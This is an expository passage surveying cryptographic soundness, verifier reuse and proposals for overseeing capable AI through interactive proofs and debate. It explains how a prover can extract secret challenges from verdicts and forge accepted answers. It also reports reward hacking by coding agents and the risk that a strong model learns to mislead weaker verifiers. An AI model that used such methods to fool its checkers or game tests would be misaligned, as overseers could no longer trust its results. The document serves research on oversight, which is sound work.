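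Chen, Chen and colleagues showed that, for a class of proofs with simple bad challenges, the transform is easier to secure if the forger can use only very shallow circuits, which limit how many steps it can take one after another. They built a suitable hash family from a weak assumption about the limits of shallow circuits. The restriction isn't enough for all arguments. If suitable collision-resistant hash functions exist, then for every efficient hash function there is an argument that is sound against ordinary efficient provers when run live, but that a forger limited to a constant number of layers can defeat after the transform. A capable AI isn't limited to shallow circuits, so the positive result gives little assurance against one.

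### The gap between these hashes and SHA-256

Computing one of the LWE-based hashes means evaluating a hidden function under a commitment or encryption, while SHA-256 mixes bits by a fixed procedure. Real systems use fast functions such as SHA-256 and Poseidon, and no one has derived their correlation intractability from LWE or any similar problem. The theorems therefore show that suitable hash functions exist if the assumptions hold, but not that the ones in use are suitable.

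In *Fiat-Shamir in the Plain Model from Derandomization*, Chen, Rothblum and Tell (2024) assume that there is a function h that is fast to compute, but that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which a machine with very little memory computes h correctly. Under this assumption, h itself can serve as the hash in a version of GKR. The bad challenges in that protocol can be computed with little memory, so a forger that found a message hashing to a bad challenge would also have found an input on which a low-memory machine computes h correctly, contradicting the assumption.

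A random function has the required property with high probability, so Chen, Rothblum and Tell consider it plausible that some explicit functions have it too. They suggest SHA-256 as a candidate for practical use. Their certificates need no common reference string, and the verifier is deterministic, so anyone can predict everything it does.

The guarantee covers only "uniform" provers, which use one algorithm for inputs of every size, with no extra information stored for each size. This restriction matters because false certificates may well exist for a fixed function, and a prover that had one stored could send it. The theorem also describes only what happens as inputs grow, so it gives no estimate of the work needed to forge a certificate against SHA-256 at its actual size.

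### When the prover is a cryptanalyst

A computational guarantee depends on what the prover can do, not on what cryptographers have published. This matters when the prover is an AI, because AI systems found several new attacks on cryptographic schemes in 2026.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes results from July by its model Claude Mythos Preview, which found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The model took about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in lattices. The attack reduces the number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. It uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic says the attack doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general, and HAWK relies on a different problem from plain LWE.

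The model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of the AES-128 cipher by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is not practical because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, and AES is not normally the hash in a Fiat–Shamir certificate.

The same post also reports that the model improved attacks on the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by a factor of less than ten. This result is less dramatic but more relevant here, because several proof systems use Poseidon to compute their challenges. A tenfold gain would remove just over 3 bits of security, reducing an attack of 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²⁵, for instance.

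People may be slow to confirm such attacks even when the model reports them. Anthropic says that the model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that attacks that recover real keys are easy to check but claimed speed-ups are not, and that models are better at producing results that merely look real. A dishonest prover doesn't face this delay, because it can test its forgeries against the public verification procedure.

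#### The quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that unreleased Claude models had found for certain structured lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. This means it takes roughly n^(log n) steps for a problem of size n with a fixed number of structured components. For very large n, that is far fewer steps than an exponential-time algorithm takes.

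Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored the structure of such lattices. The new attack exploits it. It isn't practical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for encryption keys and signatures that should resist quantum computers. CIRG estimates that breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

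This algorithm does not apply to plain LWE, which is unstructured. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026), the other three papers in the release increased Anthropic's confidence in cryptography based on unstructured lattices. CIRG also regards the findings as meaningful evidence that such cryptography is secure. The assumption behind Peikert and Shiehian's work is therefore better supported than the assumptions behind systems that use structured lattices for speed.

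One line of work from 2026 does reach plain LWE, though only in theory. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that testing whether a logical formula has a solution takes exponential time in the worst case. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote with much prompting from Smart, builds on OpenAI's method to derive slightly sub-exponential attacks on structured LWE. It also extends the approach to "dense" LWE, in which the equations have no special structure.

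The note finds no realistic problem size at which its attack would beat existing ones. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store. In the structured case, the running time's exponent is smaller than n by a factor of only about √(log n). An attack that slow would be consistent even with the sub-exponential assumption of Jawale and colleagues. A quasi-polynomial attack on plain LWE would refute that assumption, but nobody has published one.

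#### The weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

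This gives indirect evidence that plain LWE and SHA-2 are safe from these weaknesses. A practical attack on plain LWE would probably threaten ML-KEM too, because an attacker can ignore the structure of ML-KEM's lattices and treat them as unstructured. Another of the standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions such as SHA-2, so a serious flaw in SHA-2 would probably affect it. Neither inference is conclusive, and the properties SLH-DSA needs from its hash function are different from correlation intractability.

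The weaknesses may matter more for other parts of a certificate. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla understands there has been a substantial advance, without quantum computers, against at least one widely used public-key system. If that advance concerns discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, it could undermine systems such as Bulletproofs and common versions of Plonk, whose commitments are secure only if those logarithms are hard to compute. A prover that could compute them could open a commitment to more than one value and so forge certificates, even with a perfect hash function.

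The Chaum–Pedersen protocol would still be sound in that case, because it is a proof. Even a prover who can compute discrete logarithms has only one bad challenge for each pair of commitments. However, an observer with the same ability could learn the secret exponent.

An attack can also succeed without solving the underlying hard problem. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for flaws in published cryptographic schemes and found eight that failed at their designers' stated settings or did not meet their designers' stated claims. In each case, the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the assumption that the problem is hard. One was a lattice-based commitment that anyone could open to any message. Another was a hash for signatures that gave two different messages the same output. A certificate built on either could fail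 even if every lattice problem were as hard as cryptographers believe.

#### Soundness that survives cryptanalysis

Peikert and Shiehian's construction lets the designer choose whether soundness or the secrecy of the private input depends on the lattice assumption. If the public string uses the dummy function and a random matrix, the certificate is an argument with non-adaptive soundness. A prover that could solve SIS might forge it, but the private input would stay hidden even from an observer with unlimited computing power.

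The trusted party can instead generate the public string with the bad-challenge function already in place, using the matrix for which no forging inputs exist. The certificate is then a proof, meaning that no false claim has a certificate that passes, except with negligible probability over the choice of string. Even a prover that had secretly solved LWE could not find one. Breaking LWE would expose only the private input. The verifier must trust whoever generated the string, because it can't tell from the string itself which version it has received.

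## Does soundness survive many queries to the same verifier?

A verifier in regular use checks many certificates, and the prover often learns the verdicts. Even if the verifier doesn't announce them, a customer's refund request reveals that a certificate was rejected. Whether verdicts help the prover depends on whether the challenges are fresh, public or secret.

### Fresh and public challenges

If the verifier draws a fresh challenge for each certificate, earlier verdicts give the prover no information about the next challenge. Each false certificate passes with probability at most ε, so the chance of at least one false acceptance in N attempts is at most N × ε, even if the prover changes its strategy after every verdict. With ten Freivalds tests per product, a false product passes with probability at most 1/1024, and a prover that sends 1,000 of them has up to a 62% chance of getting at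 least one accepted. With 40 tests per product, the chance of any false acceptance in a million attempts is less than one in a million.

If the challenge is a fixed public string, the prover can run the verifier's check itself and learn each verdict before sending anything, so reusing the string gives it no new information. The N × ε bound doesn't apply, because a forgery that passes once will pass every time. Soundness must instead be adaptive, since the prover can study the string before choosing a claim. A string that lets no false claim pass can be reused indefinitely, but the string in an argument system is safe only until the prover has enough computing power to find a forgery.

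### How verdicts leak a secret

A fixed secret challenge is different, because the prover can't run the check itself and may learn something from each verdict. Suppose a verifier runs Freivalds' test on 20-by-20 matrices, always with the same secret 20-bit vector r. The prover computes the product AB correctly, then adds 1 to one entry in column j. The two sides of the test now differ by the j-th bit of r, so the verifier accepts exactly when that bit is 0. Twenty such products, one for each column, reveal all of r, and the prover can then construct a wrong product that passes the test for any pair of matrices.

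The secret leaks this quickly because one vector of bits misses up to half of all errors. Suppose instead that the verifier keeps 40 secret vectors and accepts only if all 40 tests pass. The altered product now passes only if the j-th bit is 0 in every vector, so the prover expects a rejection and will almost certainly get one. Since true products always pass, the prover can predict every verdict until a false product is accepted, and it learns nothing from verdicts it can predict. The chance of at least one false acceptance in N attempts is therefore still at most N × ε.

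After a false product has passed once, the next one is just as unlikely to pass if the verifier draws fresh challenges. But if the verifier keeps the same secret vectors, the prover can add the error that passed to any later product of the same size, and the verifier will accept it every time.

More detailed verdicts also reveal more about the vectors. If the verifier reports the result of each of the 40 tests separately, one altered product reveals the j-th bit of all 40 vectors, and 20 products again reveal every bit.

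In Freivalds' test, the product is the whole certificate, so a true claim can't come with a bad certificate. Most other systems have a separate certificate, and a prover can attach a defective one to a true claim. If the secret determines whether the verifier detects the defect, each verdict can leak up to one bit of information about the secret before the prover has made any false claims.

### Delegation schemes that depend on secret verdicts

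This problem affected early schemes for delegating computation, in which a client pays a worker to compute a function F. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) builds such a scheme in stages. In the simplest version, the client will need F(x) for a random input x. In advance, it computes F(r) itself for another random input r from the same distribution. It later sends the worker x and r in random order and checks the answer for r. The worker can't tell which input is which, so it has at most a 1/2 chance of giving a wrong answer for x alone.

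Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to non-random inputs. The worker computes on an encryption of x, which looks just like the encryptions of zeros that the client prepared in advance. Using many copies of each makes the chance of successful cheating tiny.

The client can safely use the prepared inputs only once, because a worker that recognises them can answer them correctly and cheat on the others. To reuse them, Chung and colleagues use an idea that Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno published in 2009. The client encrypts its entire message under another key, so the worker computes its replies without seeing the questions. The client saves work only if it reuses the inputs, because preparing them takes at least about as much work as computing F.

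The worker may see any number of these encrypted questions, but the guarantee ends once the worker learns that the client has rejected an answer. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno's security definition keeps all verdicts secret from the worker. Chung and colleagues end the security game at the first rejection, and they note that the two definitions are equivalent if the client stores nothing but its key. A client that can't hide a rejection therefore has to discard its key and repeat the preparation. Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway later found a separate gap in the 2009 scheme's security proof, involving inputs chosen after the worker has seen the public key.

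In Chung and colleagues' second scheme, replacing the key takes less work for the client. The worker does most of the preparation under encryption, in an exchange of four messages, and proves that it did so correctly. In a "pipelined" version, the client holds several keys, retires any key involved in a rejection, and prepares replacements in the background. The worker can then see every verdict. However, the client may run out of keys if errors are frequent, so this version is better suited to random faults than to fraud. Chung and colleagues suggest that a client whose worker is cheating should find another.

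Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein (2011), in *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs*, aimed for "robust soundness", meaning that a prover can't get a wrong output accepted even if it learns whether earlier outputs were accepted. One of their schemes achieves this with two messages per computation and no preparation stage, so there is no stored key to protect. Its security depends on a new "knowledge of exponent" assumption. Such assumptions restrict how a cheating prover can compute certain values, and Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, calls them very strong and non-standard.

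#### One prover in several rooms

*How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) avoids knowledge assumptions by adapting a kind of proof with several provers. In such a proof, the verifier questions the provers separately and cross-checks their answers. To get the same effect with one prover, the verifier encrypts each question under a different key, and the prover answers each one without decrypting it. For a computation of t steps on an input of length n, the verifier takes about n steps, ignoring factors that grow only with powers of log t.

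Separate keys prevent each answer from carrying information about the other questions, but the prover can still correlate its answers in ways that carry no such information. Physicists call these "no-signaling" strategies, and researchers have built a multi-prover proof that is unsound against them. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum proved that the method is sound if the underlying proof withstands no-signaling strategies, and they constructed proofs that do. Their result assumes that a type of encrypted database lookup resists even attackers who run for sub-exponential time.

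The verifier needs its secret keys to read the answers. In both the adaptive and non-adaptive definitions that Kalai gives, the prover sees the public parameters, which contain the encrypted questions, and sends one certificate. The prover never learns whether the verifier accepts a certificate.

Reusing the encrypted questions for several claims is unsafe if the prover learns the verdicts, even though the questions don't depend on the claim. The prover can make a true claim and, working under the encryption, answer honestly if a certain bit of a hidden question is 0 and give a wrong answer if it is 1, so the verdict reveals that bit. To prevent this, the verifier can send new questions for every claim, which adds a message each time.

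### Secret keys that survive reuse

A scheme has "reusable soundness" if it stays sound when the prover submits many certificates and learns which ones the verifier accepted. In 2019 several groups of cryptographers achieved this for zero-knowledge certificates with a designated verifier, who needs a secret key to check them. Before then, Quach, Rothblum and Wichs (2019) explain in *Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH*, any public-key encryption scheme was enough to build certificates for a single use, but reusable certificates for every claim with an easily checked solution were known only from assumptions that already gave certificates that anyone could check.

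They started from a scheme by Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup. Like the Chaum–Pedersen protocol, it proves that one exponent x gives both X = Gˣ and Y = Hˣ. The verifier picks two secret numbers, u and v, and publishes P = Gᵘ × Hᵛ. A prover that knows x sends Pˣ as its certificate, and the verifier checks that it equals Xᵘ × Yᵛ.

In the earlier example, with arithmetic modulo 23, G = 2 and H = 3, suppose the secrets are u = 3 and v = 4. The verifier publishes P = 4. For the true claim X = 9 and Y = 13, where x = 5, the prover sends 4⁵, which is 12. The verifier computes 9³ × 13⁴, which is also 12, and accepts.

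For the false claim X = 9 and Y = 16, the only certificate that passes is 6. The prover can't work this out, even with unlimited computing power, because eleven pairs of secrets give P = 4 and each would require a different certificate. Its first guess is right with probability 1/11.

The AI learns little about u and v from the verdicts. For a true claim, the public values determine the correct certificate, so the verdict adds no information. For a false claim, each rejection rules out only one of the eleven pairs. In a real system with about 2²⁵⁶ pairs, a billion rejections would make no practical difference.

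Quach and colleagues used this scheme to certify much more general claims. They started from an idealised system in which a trusted dealer gives the prover a long list of random bits. The prover can choose which bits to show the verifier but can't change them. Cryptographers had already built zero-knowledge certificates that are sound against any prover in this setting.

To replace the dealer, the public string lists random numbers h₁, h₂, and so on. The prover picks a secret exponent y and commits to it by sending gʸ, which also determines h₁ʸ, h₂ʸ, and the rest. Each power supplies one bit, and the construction combines these bits with random bits from the public string. To show a bit, the prover reveals the corresponding power and attaches a Cramer–Shoup certificate that it used the same exponent. A dishonest prover can still choose y to its advantage, but the commitment is short, so a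 union bound over all possible commitments limits that advantage.

The system remains sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power, sees the public string and a very large number of verdicts, and chooses each new claim based on what it has seen. Only the secrecy of the private input depends on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, that hʸ is hard to compute from g, gʸ and h.

*New Constructions of Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs* (Lombardi, Quach and colleagues, 2019) shows how to get reusable soundness from either the Diffie–Hellman assumption or LWE. Both papers also have versions in which the verifier generates its own key pair, so a trusted party only has to supply a random string.

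### Removing the secret

Another solution is to have no secret key. Couteau and Hofheinz (2019), in *Designated-verifier pseudorandom generators, and their applications*, built reusable certificates from the same Diffie–Hellman assumption and found that anyone can check them if the underlying group has a pairing. This operation replaces the secret key by letting the verifier compare hidden exponents without learning them.

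Kalai, Paneth and Yang (2019), in *How to Delegate Computations Publicly*, used pairings to delegate any polynomial-time computation. The prover sends one message, and anyone can check it using a common reference string. Their first construction needed a string that grew with the running time of the computation, so they used it to build a second with a short string. The prover may see everything the verifier sees, and the certificate is sound as long as the prover can't break an assumption about groups with pairings. The prover gains nothing from seeing the verifier's verdicts, because it can compute them itself. The same is true of the later certificates of Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, which rely on LWE.

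Public checking also has a drawback, because the prover can test its guesses offline. A designated verifier receives every failed guess and can stop answering, so a larger soundness error is tolerable.

### Reusing a test set

Statisticians face a similar problem when they test many hypotheses on the same data. They often set aside part of the data as a "holdout" set, to check whether a pattern found in the rest is real. The check loses its value if the analyst uses its results to choose what to test next.

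Exact scores quickly reveal a hidden test's answers. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each submission receives the exact number of correct answers. Someone who submits an arbitrary set of answers, then changes one answer at a time, can learn each correct answer from whether the score goes up or down. About 1,000 submissions reveal the whole answer key. Copying the key would give a perfect score but wouldn't help with new questions.

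Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout" to slow this leak. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, holds both the training data and the holdout data. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of records that a model classifies correctly, and the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the average on each set and compares them, adding some random noise to the comparison.
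2. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget B.

The mechanism stops answering once its budget runs out. Only queries that reveal a disagreement use up the budget, because the others tell the analyst little it couldn't have predicted.

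The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that replacing one holdout record changes the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)), where B is the budget, n is the number of holdout records and σ sets the amount of noise. With 50,000 records, typical noise of 2 percentage points and a budget of 100, the exponent is 0.2, so the probability changes by at most about 22%. Answers that depend so little on individual records can't help the analyst fit the quirks of the holdout set.

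The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so an analyst can ask a great many harmless ones. The limit is stricter for bad hypotheses, which are queries on which the training data mislead. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size, so a holdout set ten times as large can handle about a hundred times as many.

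*The Generic Holdout* proposes a simpler rule of telling the analyst only whether the holdout data support a hypothesis, with no score. The reasoning is the same as for the 40 secret vectors. A useless hypothesis almost always fails, so the analyst learns almost nothing from the failure. For example, a method that guesses yes-or-no answers at random has at most about a 1 in 500 million chance of scoring 60% or more on 1,000 questions. If a million such methods are tested, the chance that at least one scores that high is at most about 1 in 500.

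### Training a model against a fixed checker

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. If a checker's verdict determines the reward, every graded answer is a query to the checker. A training run with 1,000 steps and 1,000 answers per step makes a million queries. Training favours whatever passed, even if the model doesn't remember the verdicts or intend to deceive anyone.

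Fresh challenges limit what training against the verifier can achieve. Soundness covers every strategy within the prover's computing power, including any that training produces, so false answers pass at an average rate of at most ε. If ε is 1/1024, a million false answers would earn at most about 1,000 rewards on average, and training on them couldn't raise the pass rate above 1/1024. If the checker always uses the same Freivalds vector, some false products pass every time, and training could teach the prover to produce them more often. If the fixed vectors are secret and the error is tiny, a false product will rarely pass initially, but training could reinforce one that does.

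Most checkers used in training have no such guarantee. A program can pass a set of tests and still be wrong, and nobody can state a soundness error for the tests. But researchers can let a model work against visible tests, which resemble challenges known in advance, and then run hidden tests, which resemble challenges the prover couldn't foresee. This is only an analogy, and the experiments below don't test any cryptographic claim.

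*SpecBench* (2026) applies this method to 30 large programming tasks, from parsers for a data format to operating system kernels. AI agents write each program from a specification. The visible tests check the program's features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests cover three types of command separately, while the hidden tests include queries that use all three. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 25 percentage points.

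*SpecBench* treats a positive gap as a sign that the agent has earned its visible score without meeting the specification. But the gap doesn't show why the program failed. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an honest but less capable agent could have a gap too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to prove reward hacking.

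*Countdown-Code* studies whether reward hacking that a model learns in a simple training environment carries over to realistic programming problems. Each problem has up to three visible tests, and the rest are hidden. A monitor reads each solution alongside both sets of tests and decides whether it was an attempt to cheat. The hacking rate is the percentage of solutions passing the visible tests that are confirmed as cheating, so 30 confirmed cases among 120 passing solutions give a rate of 25%. Solutions that fail the visible tests are excluded because they neither solved the problem nor earned the reward by cheating.

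Hidden tests may add little if a monitor can already read the code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. They compared hidden tests, language model judges and a check for changes to the test files as ways of detecting cheating, and also had people review the results. The language model judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Gabor and colleagues observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

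Hidden tests also become less informative with use. Comparing two versions of a model by their hidden scores takes two queries, while using those scores as a training reward takes one query for every graded answer. Because the tests stay fixed, this training leaks information about them into the model, even if the model never sees them.

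## Which proposals for overseeing AI by questioning it rely on unpredictable questions?

In several proposals, a weak verifier oversees a capable AI by questioning it. These proposals need unpredictable questions only where the verifier picks questions at random and the AI could tailor a false answer to them if it knew them in advance. Some use no random questions, and in others an opposing AI decides what the verifier looks at.

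### Models trained to convince a fixed verifier

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then prove to a verifier program written by people that the answer is correct. The verifier sends its questions one at a time, and the model answers each before receiving the next.

The verifier's soundness error, s, applies as long as the prover doesn't know the verifier's queries in advance, as Amit and colleagues note. Under that condition, it applies to every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code.

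A second measure, "Verifiability", is the share of inputs, drawn from a given distribution, for which the trained model gets its answer accepted. If a model has a Verifiability of 96% and s is 1%, at least 95% of its answers are correct. That inference fails if the model can predict the questions, because s then no longer limits how many wrong answers pass.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model is trained to imitate recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model answers a simulated verifier that draws new questions each time, and is trained on the conversations that the verifier accepts. The second method needs no recordings, but the verifier must already accept some of the model's conversations, or there is nothing to train on.

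Both methods were tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger.

After Transcript Learning, a small model with 6.3 million parameters proved 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning brought a model to just under 80%, but took more than a month on a single graphics card. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the recordings gave the best result, 96%. All these models gave the right answer more than 98% of the time, so they often found the correct divisor but couldn't prove it was correct.

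The verifier in this experiment asks no questions, and its soundness error is zero. The success rates show that a model can learn to write certificates, but the experiment doesn't test a protocol that depends on random questions.

### Verifiers that learn what to ask

In other proposals, the verifier is a neural network too. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues introduced "prover–verifier games", in which the prover sends one message and the verifier accepts or rejects it without asking any questions, so the prover has none to predict.

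Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used this format with language models in 2024. A large model alternated between an honest role and a "sneaky" one, in which it argued for wrong answers, while a smaller model learned to tell the two apart (Zhao and Kang 2026, *Lecture 13*). The smaller model became harder to fool during training. This is evidence about the provers this training produced, and it gives no bound for provers that argue differently.

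In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They prove that a verifier and prover form a valid interactive proof exactly when they approximately solve a certain game. In this game, the verifier commits to a strategy, then the prover chooses its best response. The prover may therefore know how likely the verifier is to ask each question, but not which one it will ask. The theorem concerns the worst possible input, whereas training only approximates a solution from examples.

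In one of their experiments, a verifier that could ask questions learned to tell almost perfectly whether two small networks of about ten points had the same structure. It could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for a similar point in the other. The verifier cannot do this in the one-message game, where performance did not improve.

Learning the chosen point early wouldn't help the prover if someone else had supplied the networks. The prover commits to nothing before the question arrives, so it can give the same reply either way. If the prover had designed the networks itself, knowing the point in advance would have let it make sure that point had a good match.

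Hammond and Adam-Day also study a version in which the verifier questions two provers separately. If both provers knew all the questions in advance, each could fit its answers to the other's questions, which would defeat the purpose of separating them.

Hammond and Adam-Day's second experiment was closer to practical oversight. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. Questioning either one or two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran ten conversations about each program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols did much better on this count than the verifier trained alone. This measure is closer to soundness than average accuracy is, but it covers only the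 test programs and the trained provers.

They warn that the work "should not – in its current form – be understood as guaranteeing safety". They also point out that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might work on people.

### An opponent instead of coins

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human picks the winner. In one of their experiments, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. According to Zhao and Kang, it was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. An opponent who knows where the decisive evidence is can point to what a random question would usually miss.

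*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about debates in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. It treats the task as a long computation that sometimes requires a human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The debaters predict these judgements, and the verifier asks real people as rarely as possible.

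Suppose first that people always give the same answer to the same question. In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step of the computation, debater B names a step it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The verifier needs the same number of human judgements however long the computation is, and the correct debater always wins.

This protocol uses no randomness. A might predict which step B will name, but that wouldn't help, because B chooses after reading A's steps. If A's result is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest B names a wrong one. By contrast, checking one random step out of a million would find a single wrong step with probability one in a million.

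#### When human judgements vary

The protocol uses random numbers again when people may answer the same question differently. At each step, A states the probability that the next result is a yes. Each debater then asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers, keeps only the fractional part, and records a yes if it is no larger than A's stated probability. The fractional part is unpredictable as long as one debater draws its number honestly. In a computer-checked version of the theorem, the numbers come from an outside source instead.

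B can object to any probability A states. The verifier then collects many human judgements on that one question and compares the share of yes answers with A's probability. The right side wins with probability at least 3/5, which the verifier can raise by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

A must state each probability before it knows the random total. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5 and A knows the total will be 0.5003. A can then change the answer from no to yes by stating 0.5004, an error small enough for the verifier to tolerate.

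Such tiny changes can decide the outcome. For example, a program might ask for 20,000 judgements, each equally likely to be yes or no, and accept only if each half of 10,000 contains an odd number of yes answers. It should then accept a quarter of the time. If a debater can't foresee the totals, it can barely change that figure with errors the verifier would tolerate. But if it knows all the totals in advance, it can get the program to accept nearly every time, because it needs only one total very close to 0.5 in each half and will almost certainly have several.

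#### What the opponent has to do

The debate theorems cover every dishonest debater, however powerful, but only when the other debater is honest and follows the protocol. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that two real models may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful. If one debater misses the other's error or chooses not to mention it, the verifier never checks the step that contains it.

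An honest B can also fail because the flaw is too hard to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the "obfuscated argument problem", in which a dishonest debater quickly produces an argument that would take an honest one exponential time to refute. Their theorems avoid it by covering only computations that a person could have checked by reading every step. The same three researchers returned to the problem in 2025 with prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Unpredictable questions alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the flaw would still be too hard to find.

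Experiments suggest that having models debate an opponent helps judges. Zhang and colleagues report that human and language-model judges were less accurate when questioning a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time than when judging a debate. Many of the errors people made when questioning the single model occurred because it obscured the relevant evidence.

### Sampling the human judgements

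Chen and colleagues remove the opponent and rely on random questions. No protocol with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation. If one wrong human judgement could change the result, the verifier might have to check every judgement.

They therefore assume that the computation is "robust", meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. They consider this a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgement doesn't mean much. Their argument system works as follows:

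1. The prover commits to a list of every question the computation asks and the human answer to each.
2. It proves, using Kilian's argument system, that the computation gives the claimed output when it uses these answers.
3. The verifier picks random places in the list, and the prover reveals the questions and answers there.
4. The verifier puts those questions to people and checks that the answers match.

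Suppose the computation uses a million judgements and can tolerate errors in 1% of them. To get a false output, the prover must falsify more than 10,000 answers. If the verifier checks 500 answers at random, the probability that it misses every false one is below 0.7%. But if the prover knew which 500 would be checked before committing, it could answer those correctly and falsify any number of the others. Kilian's system also uses its own random challenges, which must stay unpredictable until the prover has made the relevant commitments.

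Chen and colleagues describe another version for computations that consult a database instead of people. They encode the database as a polynomial, so the verifier can check all the lookups with one query at a random point. As in the earlier polynomial tests, the prover must commit before it learns the point.

These guarantees don't depend on the prover's training. In the systems based on Kilian's, they hold for every prover with realistic computing power. In a slower version with more rounds, they hold for provers with unlimited power, though this version still needs random questions.

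### Deliberation with a person or a language model

Zhang and colleagues make the person the verifier and allow for mistakes in carrying out the checks. The person can ask the model anything, but only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

The guarantee covers every prover, as long as the chance of a false claim passing the next check stays below a known limit whatever the model has said so far. This condition matters because a model's answers can steer a person towards questions that wouldn't expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions if each round also includes a check whose probabilities the person fixed beforehand, such as a requirement chosen uniformly at random. If the check concerns details that the model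 supplies during the conversation, the model must supply them before it learns which ones the person will check.

Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time. Requiring seven passed checks keeps the chance of accepting it below 1%. But each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim passes all seven checks about 87% of the time. Requiring 14 checks would reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than 1 in 10,000, but true claims would pass only about 75% of the time.

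#### Where questioning stopped working

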